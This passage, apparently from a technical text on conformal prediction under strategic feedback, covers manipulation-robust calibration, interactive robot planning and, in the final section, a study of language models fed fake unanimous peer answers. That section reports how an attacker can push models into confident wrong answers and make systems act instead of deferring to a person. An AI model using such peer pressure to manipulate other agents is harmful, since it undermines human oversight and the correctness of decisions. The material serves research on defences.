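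### Calibrating for the worst response

The unanimity rule gives people a clear way to influence the agent, since anyone who wants it to act has to get the bad outcomes out of its set. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) studies this kind of manipulation. It assumes that people can change the recorded situation but not the outcome, as when a customer understates a parcel's weight.

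The user lists the changes people might make, and the method replaces each calibration score with the worst score the case could have after any listed change. Suppose a parcel takes 45 minutes, and the prediction is 40 with the honest weight and 33 with the false one. The error is 5 minutes with the honest weight and 12 with the false one, so the method records 12. The method then sets the threshold from these larger scores in the usual way.

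If the original cases are exchangeable, so are their worst scores, and the usual proof applies. With probability at least 1 − α, the set contains the true outcome for every change on the list, so the agent doesn't have to know which change a person will make.

Csillag and colleagues suggest building the list of possible changes from what people want and how hard each change is for them, covering levels of effort from zero upwards. The changes may depend on the score function but not on the final threshold. If people can see the threshold, the list should include their best response to every possible threshold.

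The experiments applied the method at a 90% target to data about student dropout, spam and online shopping. In the spam test, a spammer changes an email so that the set no longer includes "spam". The experiments used both an ordinary classifier and one repeatedly retrained on manipulated data. The table gives the results for people who weigh the benefit of a change against its cost.

| Data and classifier | Ordinary conformal | Strategic method |
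|---|---|---|
| Student dropout, ordinary | 57% | 90% |
| Student dropout, retrained | 76% | 91% |
| Spam, ordinary | 15% | 91% |
| Spam, retrained | 40% | 90% |
| Shopping, ordinary | 44% | 89% |
| Shopping, retrained | 64% | 89% |

Retraining alone did not restore coverage, but it made the strategic sets smaller. The spam task has only two labels, and the strategic method added an average of 1.06 labels to each set with the ordinary classifier, compared with 0.38 with the retrained one. A filter that acts only on single-label sets could therefore decide more emails by itself with the retrained classifier.

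The method's weak point is its list of possible responses. Coverage held when people put in less effort than the list allowed for, but it could fail when they put in more, unless the list already included so much effort that any more made little difference. Csillag and colleagues bound the lost coverage by the average total variation distance between the real response and the closest one on the list. This bound is useless for non-random responses, because even slightly different ones have a distance of 1, so they recommend including some randomness.

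| | Equilibrium calibration | Performative Risk Control | Strategic Conformal Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people's response may change | Situations and outcomes | Situations and outcomes | Situations only |
| What the user must know | That L is below 1 | A safe setting and an upper limit on γ | The possible responses |
| What the guarantee covers | Outcomes at the stable predictor | Expected loss in every round | Outcomes under every listed response |
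| Effect of strong feedback | No general guarantee with informative sets | Smaller steps and more rounds | Larger sets |

Performative Risk Control has the most suitable guarantee for an agent that can't tolerate a bad period of adjustment, if the agent can find a credible limit on γ. The strategic method suits a firm that knows how people can manipulate its inputs and whose decisions don't affect the outcomes themselves. It would not suit the bank in the earlier example, because the loan changes the chance of default.

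### Controllers that change each other's behaviour

Robots that move among people or other robots face the same circular problem within seconds. A car plans its path around a forecast of where a pedestrian will walk, but the pedestrian reacts to the car, so a new plan can make the forecast wrong. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) call this a "logical deadlock" in *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming*.

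Their predictor takes the car's planned controls as an input, so its forecast includes the pedestrian's usual reaction to that plan. The car's new policy changes which plans and situations occur, but they assume the distribution of forecast errors for a given plan and situation stays fixed. They divide the possible inputs into small regions and assume this distribution changes only gradually within each region. If the distribution can shift by at most 0.02 in total variation within a region, and the forecast error may exceed its bound 5% of the time, the car uses the 97th percentile of past errors in that region instead of the 95th.

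The planner then works in two loops. It finds the best plan for the current error bounds, looks up the bounds for the new plan, and plans again with those. If the new plan is unsafe under its own bounds, the planner returns to the previous one. Wang and colleagues report success rates above 99.5% in simulated driving among pedestrians.

A pedestrian may switch abruptly from waiting to crossing. Errors then don't change gradually, and the bounds must be much wider. The planner also chooses its plan after seeing the bounds, so it can end up choosing a region whose bound is low by chance (the optimizer's curse).

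In a team of robots, each robot can affect the others' errors. In *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, Cherenson and Panagou (2026) calibrate safety margins for such teams. A margin is the amount of error a robot's controller allows for. Changing the margin changes how the robots move, which changes the errors.

Their method works in rounds.

1. The team carries out a batch of missions with the current margin r.
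2. Each mission gets one score for each class of robot, such as the largest error of any robot in that class. The robots' errors may depend on each other within a mission, but the missions must be independent.
3. The method takes a high quantile q of these scores, with an allowance for having a limited number of missions.
4. It picks a new margin r′ that is at least q + κ × |r′ − r|, where κ limits how much a mission's score can rise when the margin changes by one unit.

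The last step allows for the team's reaction before it happens, much as τ does in Performative Risk Control. So, with high probability over the calibration missions, the next mission stays within its new margin with probability at least 1 − α.

In one simulation by Cherenson and Panagou, six drones share a load, three built for light loads and three for heavy ones. The error is the difference between a drone's intended and actual force. They derived κ from the equations of motion and got about 0.11 for the light-lift drones and 0.32 for the heavy-lift ones. In simulated pairs of missions that differed only in their margins, no change in score exceeded these limits. They planned five rounds of 500 missions each, with 90% coverage and 95% confidence, and started with margins of 1.5 newtons.

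Suppose the heavy-lift drones have a quantile of 1.0 newton after the first round, and consider their margin alone. This margin can't drop straight to 1.0 newton, because a smaller margin might increase the errors. The smallest margin that passes is about 1.12 newtons. If the quantile is still 1.0 newton in the next round, the margin can fall to about 1.03 newtons.

Raising a margin is harder. If the current margin is 1.0 and the quantile is 1.2, the new margin must be about 1.30, because a larger margin may increase the errors. If κ were 1 or more, no larger margin would pass, since each extra newton of margin could add at least a newton of error. This limit doesn't depend on the units, because the margin and the error are both forces. When no margin passes, the team returns to a conservative starting margin that Cherenson and Panagou assume is safe enough.

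### Language models with wrong peers

Other agents can also undermine coverage by influencing the predictor instead of the outcomes. Hu and Su (2026) tested this in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* with language models that receive each other's answers. They used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

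Each model first answered the questions alone, and Hu and Su used half of these answers to calibrate conformal sets with a 90% coverage target. The nonconformity score was one minus the model's probability for an answer. They then gave the model the other half of the questions again, each with a made-up conversation. The six "peer" messages in it all gave the same answer or, in a mixed condition, disagreed. The results are averages over 2,000 random splits of the questions.

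When every peer gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell from 90.0% to 73.9%. At a 95% target, it fell to about 86%. When the peers disagreed or all gave the right answer, coverage rose to about 94%. In a larger test with six models and seven kinds of task, unanimously wrong peers reduced coverage to 69.8%.

The drop is larger than it may seem, because the sets were very inclusive. The threshold shared by the four models kept any answer that the model gave a probability of at least about 0.04%. For a set to miss the right answer, the peers had to push the model's probability for that answer below this level.

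Coverage under pressure varied widely between models. With a separate threshold for each, it was 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, 72% for Llama-3.1-8B, 74% for Mistral-7B and 90% for Gemma-2-9B. Qwen and Gemma had been about equally confident when answering alone, but peers' wrong answers cut the average probability of the right answer by 0.75 for Qwen and 0.15 for Gemma. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, was the most confident when answering alone, yet its coverage still fell to 63%. Hu and Su also found that an attacker could concentrate the misses on the questions the models were least sure about and get a system to act on a wrong answer instead of asking a person.

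Reweighting can't restore coverage if the input is the question alone, because the questions don't change and so every weight is 1. If the input includes the conversation, the weights depend on how likely each conversation is, and an attacker can change that at any time. Recalibrating on answers given under pressure restored 90.0% coverage when Hu and Su combined the four models into one predictor. But the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options, and the defender has to know in advance which questions will come with pressure.

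This experiment tested only how the peers' messages affect the model. The messages were fixed text, so the peers didn't react to the model or its sets. In a real group, each model's answer would also influence the others, and a mistake could spread before any model saw the correct outcome.

If the questions themselves haven't changed, an agent can keep its calibration valid by computing its prediction set from the answer it gives alone, before it reads anything from its peers. But it then loses their help when they are right. It could instead calibrate on the worst of several made-up conversations, as in Strategic Conformal Prediction, which would let it read the messages but would probably make its sets larger. Hu and Su list worst-case methods of this kind among the defences that nobody has yet tested in this setting.
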